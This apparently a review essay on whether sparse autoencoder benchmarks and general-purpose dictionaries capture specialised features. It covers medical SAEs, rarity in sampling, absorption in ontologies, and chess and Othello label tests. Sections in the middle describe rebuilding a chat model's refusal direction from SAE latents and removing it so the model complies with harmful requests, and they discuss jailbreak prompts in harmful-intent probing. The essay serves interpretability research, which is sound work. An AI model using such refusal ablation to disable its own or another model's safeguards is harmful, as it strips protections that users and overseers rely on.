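If none of these latents overlapped, there would be 795 of them, or 1.2% of a dictionary of 65,000 latents. Adding five latents for each of the 113 sae-probes datasets would bring the share to about 2%. The RAVEL and unlearning tests select further latents, but only the unlearning test uses specialised text to select them.

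A small sample can be representative if it is chosen at random, but nobody chose these concepts at random. Large labelled datasets already existed for them, so nearly all of them are common, and SAEs trained on synthetic data recover common features best. The 1.2% sample therefore probably makes the dictionary look better than it is.

### Rare concepts in 2 million tokens

Automated interpretability doesn't depend on labelled concepts, but it draws its 1,000 latents only from those that fire on a 2-million-token sample of the Pile.

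Suppose a latent tracks a concept that appears once per million tokens. An SAE trained on 500 million tokens encounters the concept about 500 times, which may be enough to learn it. The evaluation sample should contain it twice. If r is the rate per token, N the number of tokens, and mentions are independent, the chance that the sample contains no mention is

$$P(\text{absent}) = e^{-rN} = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$$

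So there is a 13.5% chance that the latent never fires, in which case it looks dead and cannot be selected. Even if it fires, it may not fire often enough to be scored. Scoring requires four passages in which the latent is active, in addition to those the language model needs to write the description.

| Mentions per million tokens | Expected in 2 million | Chance of none | Chance of fewer than four |
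|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 13.5% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 82% | over 99.9% |

Real mentions cluster, which makes a sample even more likely to miss a rare concept. An article about a rare disease, for example, names it repeatedly. If mentions come in groups of five, a concept with the same average rate should appear in 0.4 groups per 2 million tokens, and the chance of finding none rises to 67%.

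This arithmetic applies only to concepts that are rare in the Pile. The Pile includes many biomedical papers, so much medical vocabulary appears far more often than once per million tokens. The problem is more serious for rare diseases and for writing that is rarely public, such as hospital notes. It is easy to fix, because anyone can run the same SAE on 2 million tokens of cardiology text instead.

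### Ten medical latents in a thousand

Suppose 1% of the latents that fire are medical. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about ten medical latents, usually between four and sixteen, which is too few to affect the overall score much.

An SAE might score 0.84 on automated interpretability, like the one in Chanin's noise test. If all ten medical latents had worthless descriptions and scored 0.71, the level of a judge that always answers "no", the overall score would fall by about 0.001. A reliable gap requires 0.016, so this score would not reveal that the SAE had failed completely on medicine.

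The dilution is worse for narrower fields. If 13 of 65,000 latents concern cardiology, 82% of random samples contain none of them. But this example has only about 650 medical latents in total, so a researcher could test them all if they could first identify them, perhaps by comparing how often latents fire on medical and general text.

### Choosing the wrong latent

Running k-sparse probing on labelled medical text would avoid these sampling problems, but two of SAEBench's settings could still cause it to miss a good latent. One setting truncates each text to 128 tokens. A hospital discharge letter may run to a thousand tokens and open with names, dates and the reason for admission, so a diagnosis at token 400 would be cut off before probing.

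The other possible reason is the rule for choosing latents, which compares average activations between passages with and without the concept. Suppose half the texts in a set mention a blood thinner, once each. One latent fires at strength 10 only on the drug's name. Another fires at strength 1 on every token of clinical writing, which makes up 90% of the texts that mention the drug and 60% of those that don't.

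| Latent | Average with the drug | Average without | Difference | Accuracy as a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug name | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 100% |
| Clinical writing | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 65% |

With k = 1, the test selects the clinical-writing latent because its difference is larger, and reports an accuracy of 65%. The dictionary contains a perfect latent, but the test discards it before training the probe. This is less likely to happen with languages or news topics.

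### A judge that accepts shallow descriptions

SAEBench uses GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from 2024, for automated interpretability. Suppose the model describes a latent for atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, as "heart problems". Few of the random passages in the test will be about the heart, so the judge will sort nearly all of them correctly. A cardiologist would reject the description because it also covers heart attacks, faulty valves and every other rhythm disorder.

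One of O'Neill and colleagues' medical latents may be an example. It is labelled "Lapse Feature" and has an F1 of 0.97, and its sample passages concern prolapse of the mitral valve and of the uterus. The latent might respond to organs slipping out of place, or it might respond to the letters "lapse", in which case it would also fire on a relapse of leukaemia. The score is compatible with both explanations, and only passages chosen to distinguish them would show which is correct.

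The judge's lack of expertise may matter less than how easy the comparison is. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that language models' judgements correlate with people's, and newer models know much more medicine than GPT-4o-mini. But even a cardiologist acting as the judge would get a high score using the label "heart problems" if none of the other passages mentioned the heart.

### Alphabets and ontologies

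Another problem with the absorption test is that a specialised hierarchy can differ from spelling in structure as well as subject. Spelling has two levels, and every word has exactly one first letter. An ontology, which is an expert-maintained hierarchy of a field's concepts, can have more levels and place a concept in several categories. For example, atrial fibrillation is a type of arrhythmia, which is a type of heart disease, which is a type of disease. Bacterial pneumonia is both a lung disease and an infection. Categories also vary in size, with two subtypes in some and hundreds in others.

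A deeper concept hierarchy increases the reward for absorption. On "short", full absorption lets the SAE use one fewer active latent. Without absorption, atrial fibrillation needs four active latents, one for itself and one for each of its three ancestors, so the SAE can use up to three fewer. It might also absorb "disease" but not "arrhythmia", or the reverse. A two-level test can't distinguish these outcomes, though the difference would matter a great deal to someone using the "arrhythmia" latent.

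A general latent may miss common subtypes more often than rare ones. A subtype needs its own latent to absorb the general feature, and the rarest subtypes probably don't have one. A latent for arrhythmias might therefore fire on obscure rhythm disorders but miss atrial fibrillation, one of the most common. A user who checked it on a few unusual cases would overestimate its reliability.

Replacing the alphabet with an ontology is also difficult in practice. SAEBench runs its absorption test on single vocabulary tokens without context, but many disease names span several tokens, and doctors often abbreviate them. An ontology-based test would therefore need real texts with each mention labelled. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* measures absorption from labels and activations alone, without a probe. This would save work in a field with thousands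 of concepts, but without the probe, the test doesn't check whether the language model represents the parent concept.

### The case for generic tests

A defender of SAEBench could reply that O'Neill and colleagues criticise it for not doing something it was never meant to do. Karvonen and colleagues call sparse probing and absorption "diagnostic in nature", and researchers often use the suite to compare ways of training SAEs. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), for example, uses five of its metrics to evaluate a method of transforming activations before training. For that purpose, the professions and product categories only serve to test whether a method separates concepts well, and any concepts with trustworthy labels might do. A word's first letter is a more trustworthy label than a diagnosis, which experts may dispute.

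This reply is most convincing for absorption. The proof that a sparsity penalty rewards absorption depends on how often the parent and child features occur, not on what they mean. Karvonen and colleagues expect the problem wherever one concept implies another, as India implies Asia and red implies colour. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats absorption, hierarchy and polysemanticity as a single relation at three levels of sparsity. If sparsity is the cause, a design that reduces absorption on letters should also reduce it on diseases. The amount of absorption might differ, but the designs would rank in the same order.

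Some benchmark results for SAEs could well change with the subject, since they already vary with the concepts and language model tested. The same SAEs ranked differently on families of everyday concepts, such as months and animals, than on first letters. Karvonen and colleagues found that reconstruction trends were consistent between Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, but that patterns in sparse probing, absorption, SCR and TPP differed substantially. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which concerns image models, similarly argues that structural metrics transfer across domains but that functional evaluation needs adapting to visual concepts.

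Rarity is probably the most likely reason for rankings to differ. In Chanin's main synthetic model, the correlation between one-latent probing scores and dictionary quality fell from 0.70 for common features to 0.01 for single features too rare to be in the dictionary. For combinations of two or three such features, it was −0.29. So a better dictionary gave no advantage on the rare features, though this didn't hold in every variant of the model. SAE designs may also differ in how they treat rare features, as TopK SAEs did in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data.

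The defence also works only for SAEs with the same training data. An SAE trained on medical text will probably do worse than a general-purpose one on product reviews, but may do better on diagnoses. O'Neill and colleagues compare SAEs that differ in this way, so a generic ranking would be of little use to them even if rankings of designs carried over perfectly.

### Comparing the rankings

Researchers could test whether rankings of SAE designs carry over from generic tests to specialised ones by scoring the same SAEs on one test of each kind and computing the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A high correlation would mean that the generic test is good enough for choosing a design. A low correlation would support O'Neill and colleagues, but only if different generic tests produce similar rankings.

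In Chanin's audit, rankings of similar SAEs barely agreed across tests. Even k-sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4, though the concepts were the same. Chanin also cites work by Dehghani and colleagues in which using different subsets of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, substantially changed the ranking of the models. So if a test on news topics and a test on diseases had a correlation of only 0.3, the medical subject matter might have nothing to do with it.

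A fairer experiment would change only the concepts, running sparse probing on two separate sets of generic concepts and one set of medical concepts. If scores on every pair of sets correlated at about 0.8, the subject would make little difference. If scores on the two generic sets correlated at 0.8 with each other but at only 0.2 with scores on the medical set, the subject would matter. If scores on the generic sets correlated at only 0.2 with each other, the experiment would be uninformative. Adding a set of rare everyday concepts, such as the names of small villages, would help show whether any disagreement comes from medicine or from rarity.

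Noise lowers all these figures. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning the share of the variation in each score that reflects real differences between SAEs, then approximately

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation would be only about 0.5 even if they truly rank the SAEs identically. A medical test with few labelled examples will probably be noisier than a generic one, so the correlation between them will look too low unless researchers repeat the runs and correct for the noise.

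Finding enough comparable SAEs is also hard. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200, but these differ in width and L0, which affect most of the scores. Two tests could agree only because both give higher scores at a moderate L0. With width and L0 fixed, only the seven designs are left to compare, and a rank correlation across seven items has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 95% level. A convincing experiment would need more designs, or comparisons at many settings with an adjustment for L0.

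A generic test can rank SAE designs correctly for a specialised domain without showing how well any of them works there. Suppose three SAEs score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 on professions, and 0.60, 0.56 and 0.53 on rare heart disorders, where guessing would score 0.50. The rankings are identical, so the profession scores are enough to choose among the three. But a cardiologist who used the top-ranked SAE would still do little better than guessing on the heart disorders.

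## Do general-purpose dictionaries lack specialised features?

A better test can reveal a latent that the standard tests overlook, but it can't help if the SAE never learned the feature. The main reason to expect missing features is that an SAE has a fixed number of latents. Each latent lowers the training error in proportion to how often it fires and how much error it removes each time.

Suppose an SAE has room for one more latent. To use invented numbers, a latent for the word "often" would remove 1 unit of error per use, and a latent for infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever) would remove 5 units per use.

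| Latent | Uses per million tokens of web text | Error removed | Uses per million tokens of medical text | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "often" | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1 | 5 | 100 | 500 |

If an SAE trained on web text has room for only one more feature, it does better to learn the word "often" than a particular disease, while the reverse is true for an SAE trained on medical text. A wider SAE would have room for both, but it would still leave out some rarer concept.

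### SAEs trained on medical exams

O'Neill and colleagues tested this argument by training SAEs only on medical text, using about 195,000 question-and-answer examples (roughly 50 million tokens). They trained the SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with widths from about 16,000 to about 1 million latents. The SAEs used JumpReLU, the learned-threshold design of Gemma Scope. At every L0, the medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs and recovered more of the language model's loss.

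The paper doesn't make clear whether 15–20% means percentage points or a relative increase. Starting from 0.70, a 20% improvement would reach 0.90 if it means percentage points and 0.84 if it is relative. Either would be a large gain from changing only the training data.

However, the test text is the kind that only the medical SAEs were trained on. O'Neill and colleagues give no scores on general text, where Gemma Scope would presumably do better, and they don't mention setting any medical text aside for testing. They trained for 49 million tokens, so each passage was used about once, which limits memorisation. But the widest SAE has one latent for every 47 training tokens, so it could still have memorised some of the text.

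The text is also narrow in ways unrelated to medicine. About 94% of the examples come from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. O'Neill and colleagues formatted every example the same way, as one string containing the question, options, correct answer and any explanation. An SAE trained on this text can devote latents to the layout of answer options and the style of exam explanations, which would improve its reconstruction without any medical knowledge. If an SAE trained on law exams in the same format reconstructed the medical questions nearly as well, most of the gain would come from the format.

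All three authors worked for Parsed, a London company. Their essay *Why mechanistic interpretability needs a paradigm inversion* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) lists them at another company, Baseten, and describes their research as focused on healthcare. They may therefore have had a commercial interest in the result, which is another reason to replicate it independently.

### Dark matter

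O'Neill and colleagues also analysed what the reconstruction errors consist of, because an error alone doesn't show that an SAE lacks a feature. They used a method that Engels and colleagues introduced in 2024. If the language model represents a feature as a direction and the SAE has no latent for it, the feature's contribution stays in the error, and a linear function of the original activation should predict that contribution. Engels and colleagues call such unlearned structure "dark matter".

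For an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, the method fits a matrix B and an offset c that predict the error as well as possible:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = Bx + c$$

The R² of this prediction is the share of the error that is linearly predictable. The nonlinear remainder is the share of the activation's variance that stays unexplained after adding the predicted error to the reconstruction:

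$$\text{nonlinear remainder} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + \hat{e})$$

In their essay, O'Neill and colleagues put the linearly predictable share at up to 70–80% of the error for general-purpose SAEs. The medical SAEs had a lower share and a higher nonlinear remainder. The invented numbers below fit this pattern:

| | General-purpose SAE | Medical SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained by the SAE | 30% | 15% |
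| Share of the error that is linearly predictable | 75% | 20% |
| Linear part, as a share of all variance | 22.5% | 3% |
| Nonlinear remainder, as a share of all variance | 7.5% | 12% |

In this example, the medical SAE has half the total error but a larger nonlinear remainder. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remainder as "smaller", which is true of the total error but seems to contradict their own measure of the nonlinear part. They also conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, but a larger nonlinear remainder fits poorly with that conclusion.

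Linear predictability is also an imperfect sign of missing features. An SAE that found every direction but halved every strength would have an error of x/2, which a linear map predicts perfectly, even though no feature is missing. O'Neill and colleagues checked for this shrinkage and found almost none in either set of SAEs, so shrinkage probably doesn't explain their result. A low nonlinear remainder isn't a sign of quality either, because an SAE that always outputs zero would have a remainder of zero.

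The dark matter analysis therefore gives some evidence that Gemma Scope, a general-purpose dictionary, misses directions that matter for reconstructing medical exam questions. The analysis can't identify what these directions represent. They could represent diseases or the layout of a multiple-choice question.

### "Infectious mononucleosis" and "often"

O'Neill and colleagues list ten latents from a medical SAE and nine from a Gemma Scope SAE to show what the latents represent. The F1 scores below come from automated interpretability tests.

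| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | "get" and its variations | 0.99 |
| Femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Negation or lack of association | 0.97 | Statistical measures | 0.97 |
| Conjunctions and prepositions for exceptions | 0.92 | Images in medical contexts | 0.91 |

The medical list is clearly more clinical, but both lists have an average score of 0.95. A latent for "often" scores almost as well as one for a disease because the score measures only how well the description predicts when the latent fires. Someone using these scores to choose an SAE for clinical work would have no reason to prefer the medical one.

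The lists also aren't a fair sample of the two dictionaries, since O'Neill and colleagues don't explain how they chose the latents. The medical list includes latents for negation and conjunctions, so domain-specific training didn't remove ordinary language. More importantly, O'Neill and colleagues don't report searching Gemma Scope for a mononucleosis latent, and it could have one that isn't among the nine listed.

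The paper also compares interpretability scores for larger samples, but there the medical SAE has about 65,000 latents and the Gemma Scope SAE about 32,000. In SAEBench, automated interpretability tended to improve with width, so the mismatch probably favours the medical SAE. The essay claims better results "across all relevant metrics" after controlling for dictionary size, but this comparison doesn't control for it. Scoring also excludes any latent with fewer than 250 examples, or about five per million tokens of exam text, which removes many of the rare concepts that the capacity argument is about.

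Comparing the dictionaries directly would be more informative. O'Neill and colleagues match the latents of the two SAEs by direction, but they don't report how many medical latents lack a counterpart in Gemma Scope. Even that number would be hard to interpret without a baseline, because two SAEs trained on the same text with different random seeds also have many unmatched latents.

Like the claim about absorption, other claims in the paper lack reported results. The discussion section cites steering experiments in which the medical latents gave more precise control of the model, but the paper doesn't show these experiments. The abstract mentions human evaluations of the latents, while the methods describe only an automated procedure.

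### The missing London boroughs

In a more direct search in 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but their SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them, according to O'Neill and colleagues.

This is good evidence of a gap in the dictionary, because the model's outputs showed knowledge of the boroughs and the researchers looked for the latents by name. It isn't conclusive, since the model might represent some boroughs as combinations of other features, such as a location and a type of place. But if a dictionary of that size has no latent for a part of London with hundreds of thousands of residents, it very likely lacks latents for many rare diseases too.

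The borough example also shows that the problem isn't limited to technical fields. Templeton and colleagues found that the chance of a concept having its own latent depended closely on how often the concept appeared in the training data. A common medical term may therefore be more likely to have one than an obscure place name.

### The refusal direction

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, ran the controlled comparison that the medical study lacks. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings, 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens each. They trained one on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, then tested each on both kinds of text.

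| SAE trained on | Variance explained on chat | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each SAE did about 6 percentage points better than the other on its own kind of text. If O'Neill and colleagues had tested both sets of SAEs on web text, they might have found a similar reversal. A general-purpose SAE's worse reconstruction of medical text may therefore be the usual effect of a mismatch with its training data rather than a special weakness in medicine.

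Kissane and colleagues then tried to rebuild the refusal direction from the latents of each SAE. Arditi and colleagues had found that this direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request, and that removing it stops the model from refusing. Kissane and colleagues computed the direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions by subtracting the average activation on the harmless ones from the average on the harmful ones.

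The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's top latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the Pile SAE's top three latents fired on line breaks, often in chemistry texts. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat SAE's best latent made the model comply more often than removing the Pile SAE's best latent, and slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself.

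The training data even mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. This is the clearest case of a gap in the dictionary, because the two SAEs differ only in their training data and the target is a direction that the model uses. However, Kissane and colleagues used one small model and trained only one SAE on each dataset, so they couldn't measure variation between seeds.

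A general-purpose SAE with a gap of this kind can still hold some information about refusal. The Pile SAE had a coarser latent for references to harm, which often fired on words such as "bomb". In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the base versions of six models and applied them to the chat versions. The unexplained variance rose by about 5% when they switched from web text to chat, and by another 2–3% when they switched to the chat model. The total was about 9% higher than with SAEs trained on chat. The true difference may be larger, because the chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

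Galichin and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, the top latent of a general-purpose SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, while a combination of 64 latents reached 0.51. Removing that combined direction from the chat model prevented refusals about as effectively as removing the refusal direction itself. The SAE therefore contained most of what was needed to control refusal, but no single latent represented it.

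Whether this counts as a missing feature depends on how the dictionary is used. A researcher who wants to block refusals can use the 64 latents, but one who wants to interpret the dictionary would have trouble recognising refusal in them. In either case, refusal would probably score poorly on k-sparse probing with one or five latents.

Increased feature splitting may be a drawback of very narrow training sets. One commenter on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guesses that it could occur because an SAE with few concepts to learn would have latents left over for niche combinations. The widest medical SAEs would be a good test of this, but O'Neill and colleagues report no measure of splitting.

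### Harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a related concept, whether the user of a chat model intends harm. Each prompt's label doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's safety training, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful instruction in capital letters.

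An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts, so the information was present in the model's activations. Single SAE latents did much worse. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training prompts but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar pattern across many concepts, so the specialised subject alone can't explain a poor result here.

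To test how much the training data mattered, Smith and colleagues trained the SAEs further on chat data. This closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data brought no clear further gain. Roughly half of the shortfall therefore seems to come from features that the general-purpose dictionary lacks and suitable data can add. The rest could come from general faults of SAEs, or the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept.

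Sam Marks, whose earlier method was the basis for SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal, disputes what the probing results show. He argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that work better on new data than ordinary probes. The test relies on the assumption that a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few readable concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Neel Nanda, one of the authors, replied that a large gap between the two kinds of probe still suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concept, unless harmful intent isn't a true concept for the model.

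Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions, which avoids this objection because it involves no choice of latents. This probe did significantly worse on the new prompts than one trained on the model's own activations, so the SAE had lost relevant information. The researchers seem to have used SAEs already adapted to chat, in which case a lack of chat data can't be the whole explanation.

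Higher interpretability scores didn't always accompany better probing results. When Smith and colleagues reset some of the latents before the extra training, the SAEs could become less interpretable on average and still get better at detecting harmful intent. They suggest that the brief extra training left the new latents less refined than the ones they replaced. Someone choosing an SAE by average interpretability could therefore reject the better one for the specialised task.

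### Answerability

The answerability study points to a fault in the test instead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) searched Gemma Scope for latents that track whether a model has enough information to answer a question. The search used SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a Gemma 2 chat model, and 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. The study then tested the best latents on other kinds of questions, such as equations with or without an unknown variable, and questions about the age of celebrities or unknown people.

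The best latents from layer 31 reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied greatly. Latents chosen on SQuAD at layer 20 did especially badly on the celebrity questions. On this evidence alone, one might conclude that the dictionary had no suitable latent.

But when Heindrich and colleagues searched the same layer with examples from the other datasets, they found good latents for the equations, the celebrities and a set of yes-or-no questions. These were different from the latents they had found with SQuAD, so the dictionary had usable latents that the search with SQuAD examples had missed. Combining several of the SQuAD latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single latent.

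The model may not have one general feature for answerability. A linear probe trained on SQuAD also did badly on the celebrity questions at layer 31, which suggests that the model represents "this name is unfamiliar" and "the passage doesn't contain the answer" at least partly separately. If so, finding the right latent in any dictionary would require examples that match the task. Similarly, a latent for "uncertain diagnosis" found in general medical articles might be the wrong one for heart scans, so a cardiologist should choose latents using cardiology text.

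### When the model itself changes

Users in a specialised field may also adapt the language model to that field, in which case a general-purpose SAE no longer matches the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (2026) examines this mismatch in CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. LoRA adapts a model by training a small set of added weights.

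The study compares the original CLIP with a generic SAE, an adapted CLIP with the same SAE, and the adapted CLIP with an SAE retrained for the new domain. The generic SAE became less reliable as the images differed more from ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Its reconstructions had larger errors and led to lower accuracy, and its latents were worse at distinguishing image classes. Retraining the SAE recovered much of the loss.

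This again suggests a gap in the dictionary, but the retrained SAE had seen both the new images and the adapted model, so the result doesn't separate their effects. Training an SAE for the new domain on the original CLIP would help do so. In language models, results from Kissane and colleagues and from Galichin and colleagues suggest that the data usually matters more than the change to the model.

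The CLIP study also found that standard scores for whether a latent has a single meaning can be too high after a change of domain. These scores are based on the images on which the latent fires most strongly, which can still be consistent when the latent also fires weakly on almost everything else. The study proposes a Domain-Aware Monosemanticity Score that penalises this broad firing.

### Adding a small dictionary

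If a general-purpose SAE lacks only some specialised latents, it may be unnecessary to replace the whole dictionary. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, keep the original SAE fixed and train a second one, with 1,024 latents, to predict the first one's errors on text from a single field. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs:

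$$x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

Here x̂ comes from the original SAE and ê from the small one. The small SAE takes the original activation as input and has no decoder offset, so it contributes nothing when none of its latents fire. The method is similar to the dark matter analysis, but uses a sparse set of latents instead of the linear map.

Koriagin and colleagues trained a general-purpose SAE on layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 7B, then trained a small SAE for each of three fields on 1 billion tokens of text. The loss in the table is the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

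| Text | Variance explained, original SAE | With the small SAE | Loss, original SAE | With the small SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 4.716 | 2.060 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 2.464 | 2.279 |

On general web text, the original SAE explained 0.719 of the variance, and adding any of the small SAEs changed this by at most 0.002. The new latents rarely fired on this text, so they were useful mainly in their own field. This is good evidence of a gap in the original dictionary, though it doesn't show which concepts were missing.

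Some of the gain may come simply from having more latents. The small SAE adds about five active latents per token, which would probably improve reconstruction on any text. A fairer comparison would also add 1,024 latents trained on general text and test them on chemistry.

The size of the gap also depends on the original SAE. Koriagin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. On Russian, it already explained 0.657 of the variance, close to its 0.672 on general text, and the small SAE raised this only to 0.713. On chemistry, the public SAE alone explained 0.551, slightly less than the Qwen SAE.

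Retraining the entire SAE on UN debates gave a better result on those debates (0.850) but reduced the variance explained on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. The medical SAEs might show a similar loss. Adding 1,024 ordinary, randomly initialised latents worked about as well on UN debates (0.774) as the small SAE, with only slightly more active latents. The specialised text therefore seems to matter more than the method of adding latents.

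The small SAEs can also work together. Koriagin and colleagues found that with all three in place, explained variance was still 0.770 on UN debates and 0.715 on general text. A hospital could in principle add separate dictionaries for cardiology and oncology, though two medical fields would overlap more than chemistry and Russian do.

### Code, finance and law

There is some theoretical and experimental evidence of a gap for code. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that an SAE's errors must satisfy once training has reached an optimum. A feature can stay in the errors only if it varies enough while the related latents are off. When the errors on new text violate the conditions, some change to the latents' activity would improve the result on that text. For SAEs of several sizes trained on OpenWebText, the errors on code datasets violate the conditions.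 These violations suggest that the dictionaries fit code poorly, but they don't identify a missing programming concept.

Direct comparisons of this kind are scarcer in finance and law. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) applies SAEs to a language model in finance, but that doesn't show whether an SAE trained on financial text would have better latents. The closest evidence for law is probably the experiment on UN debates, where the Qwen SAE's explained variance was only 0.026 lower than on general text, compared with 0.148 lower for chemistry. Formal political language may be close enough to ordinary web text to need few new latents, but contracts and court judgments could be different.

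## What do board games and proteins show about testing with expert labels?

Researchers know every feature in a synthetic model because they put it there, but they know almost none of the features in ordinary text. Board games and proteins lie in between. A chess program can compute where every piece stands, and biologists have spent decades recording what particular parts of proteins do. Researchers have tested SAEs against both kinds of label and found faults in the scoring that a medical test could easily share.

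### Boards that a program can label

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models trained only on lists of moves. One was trained on 16 million human chess games, and the other on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves in Othello, where players capture discs by trapping them between their own. Neither model is shown the board, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the position from both models' activations, so the models represent the board. A program can label any position without error by replaying the moves.

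The labels are yes-or-no properties of the board. Chess has 768 basic labels, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Othello has 128. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues added strategic properties, such as whether the player to move is in check or can still castle. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

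The first score, coverage, measures how well single latents track single properties. A latent becomes a detector once someone chooses a threshold, set as a fraction t of its maximum activation. For each property g in the list G, the score takes the latent i and threshold t with the highest F1, then averages over the list:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(i, t;\, g)$$

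If three properties have best F1 scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, coverage is 0.6. Other studies use "coverage" to mean the share of concepts with an adequate latent, which would be two out of three here with a cut-off of 0.5.

The second score, board reconstruction, combines predictions from multiple latents. Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 games to list the properties that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property is present whenever any latent listed for it fires, then compute the F1 of the whole predicted board.

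Coverage and reconstruction scores can differ widely. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different common arrangement of pieces that includes a knight on f3. Each fires only when the knight is there, but in only a tenth of the positions with that knight, so each has an F1 of 0.18. The coverage score for the knight is then 0.18, even though reconstruction can combine all ten latents and place the knight correctly every time.

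| Score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These are the best results of each kind for piece positions. An appendix gives 0.41 and 0.67 for what seems to be the same chess measurement, so the exact figures are uncertain. The SAEs captured most of what the models represent about the board, but often in latents narrower than "knight on f3". A test that allowed only one latent per concept would have missed much of what they captured.

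SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the older measures, loss recovered and L0, but the wider ones did better on both of the new label-based scores.

### Perfect labels with shortcuts

Error-free labels don't guarantee a good test. In chess, most pieces stay on their starting squares for several moves, so anyone who knows that a game is on its third move can guess most of the board. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with an SAE on the chess model's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.52 when they counted pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they didn't, so they excluded those pieces from the main results.

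Some of the strategic properties have similar problems, which show up in the comparison with a randomly initialised model:

| Property | Linear probe, trained model | SAE coverage, trained model | SAE coverage, random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
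| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The SAE scores 0.96 for the queen, but an SAE on an untrained network scores 0.93, presumably because queens tend to leave the board late in the game and the length of the move list indicates how far the game has gone. The untrained network's score for "can give check" probably has a different cause. A latent that fires on every position has perfect recall and a precision equal to the property's frequency p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). If a player can give check in 35% of positions, this latent scores 0.52 even though it carries no information about the position.

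The probe reaches only 0.68 on forks, where one piece attacks two others. The model may not represent forks as a direction, in which case the SAE isn't at fault.

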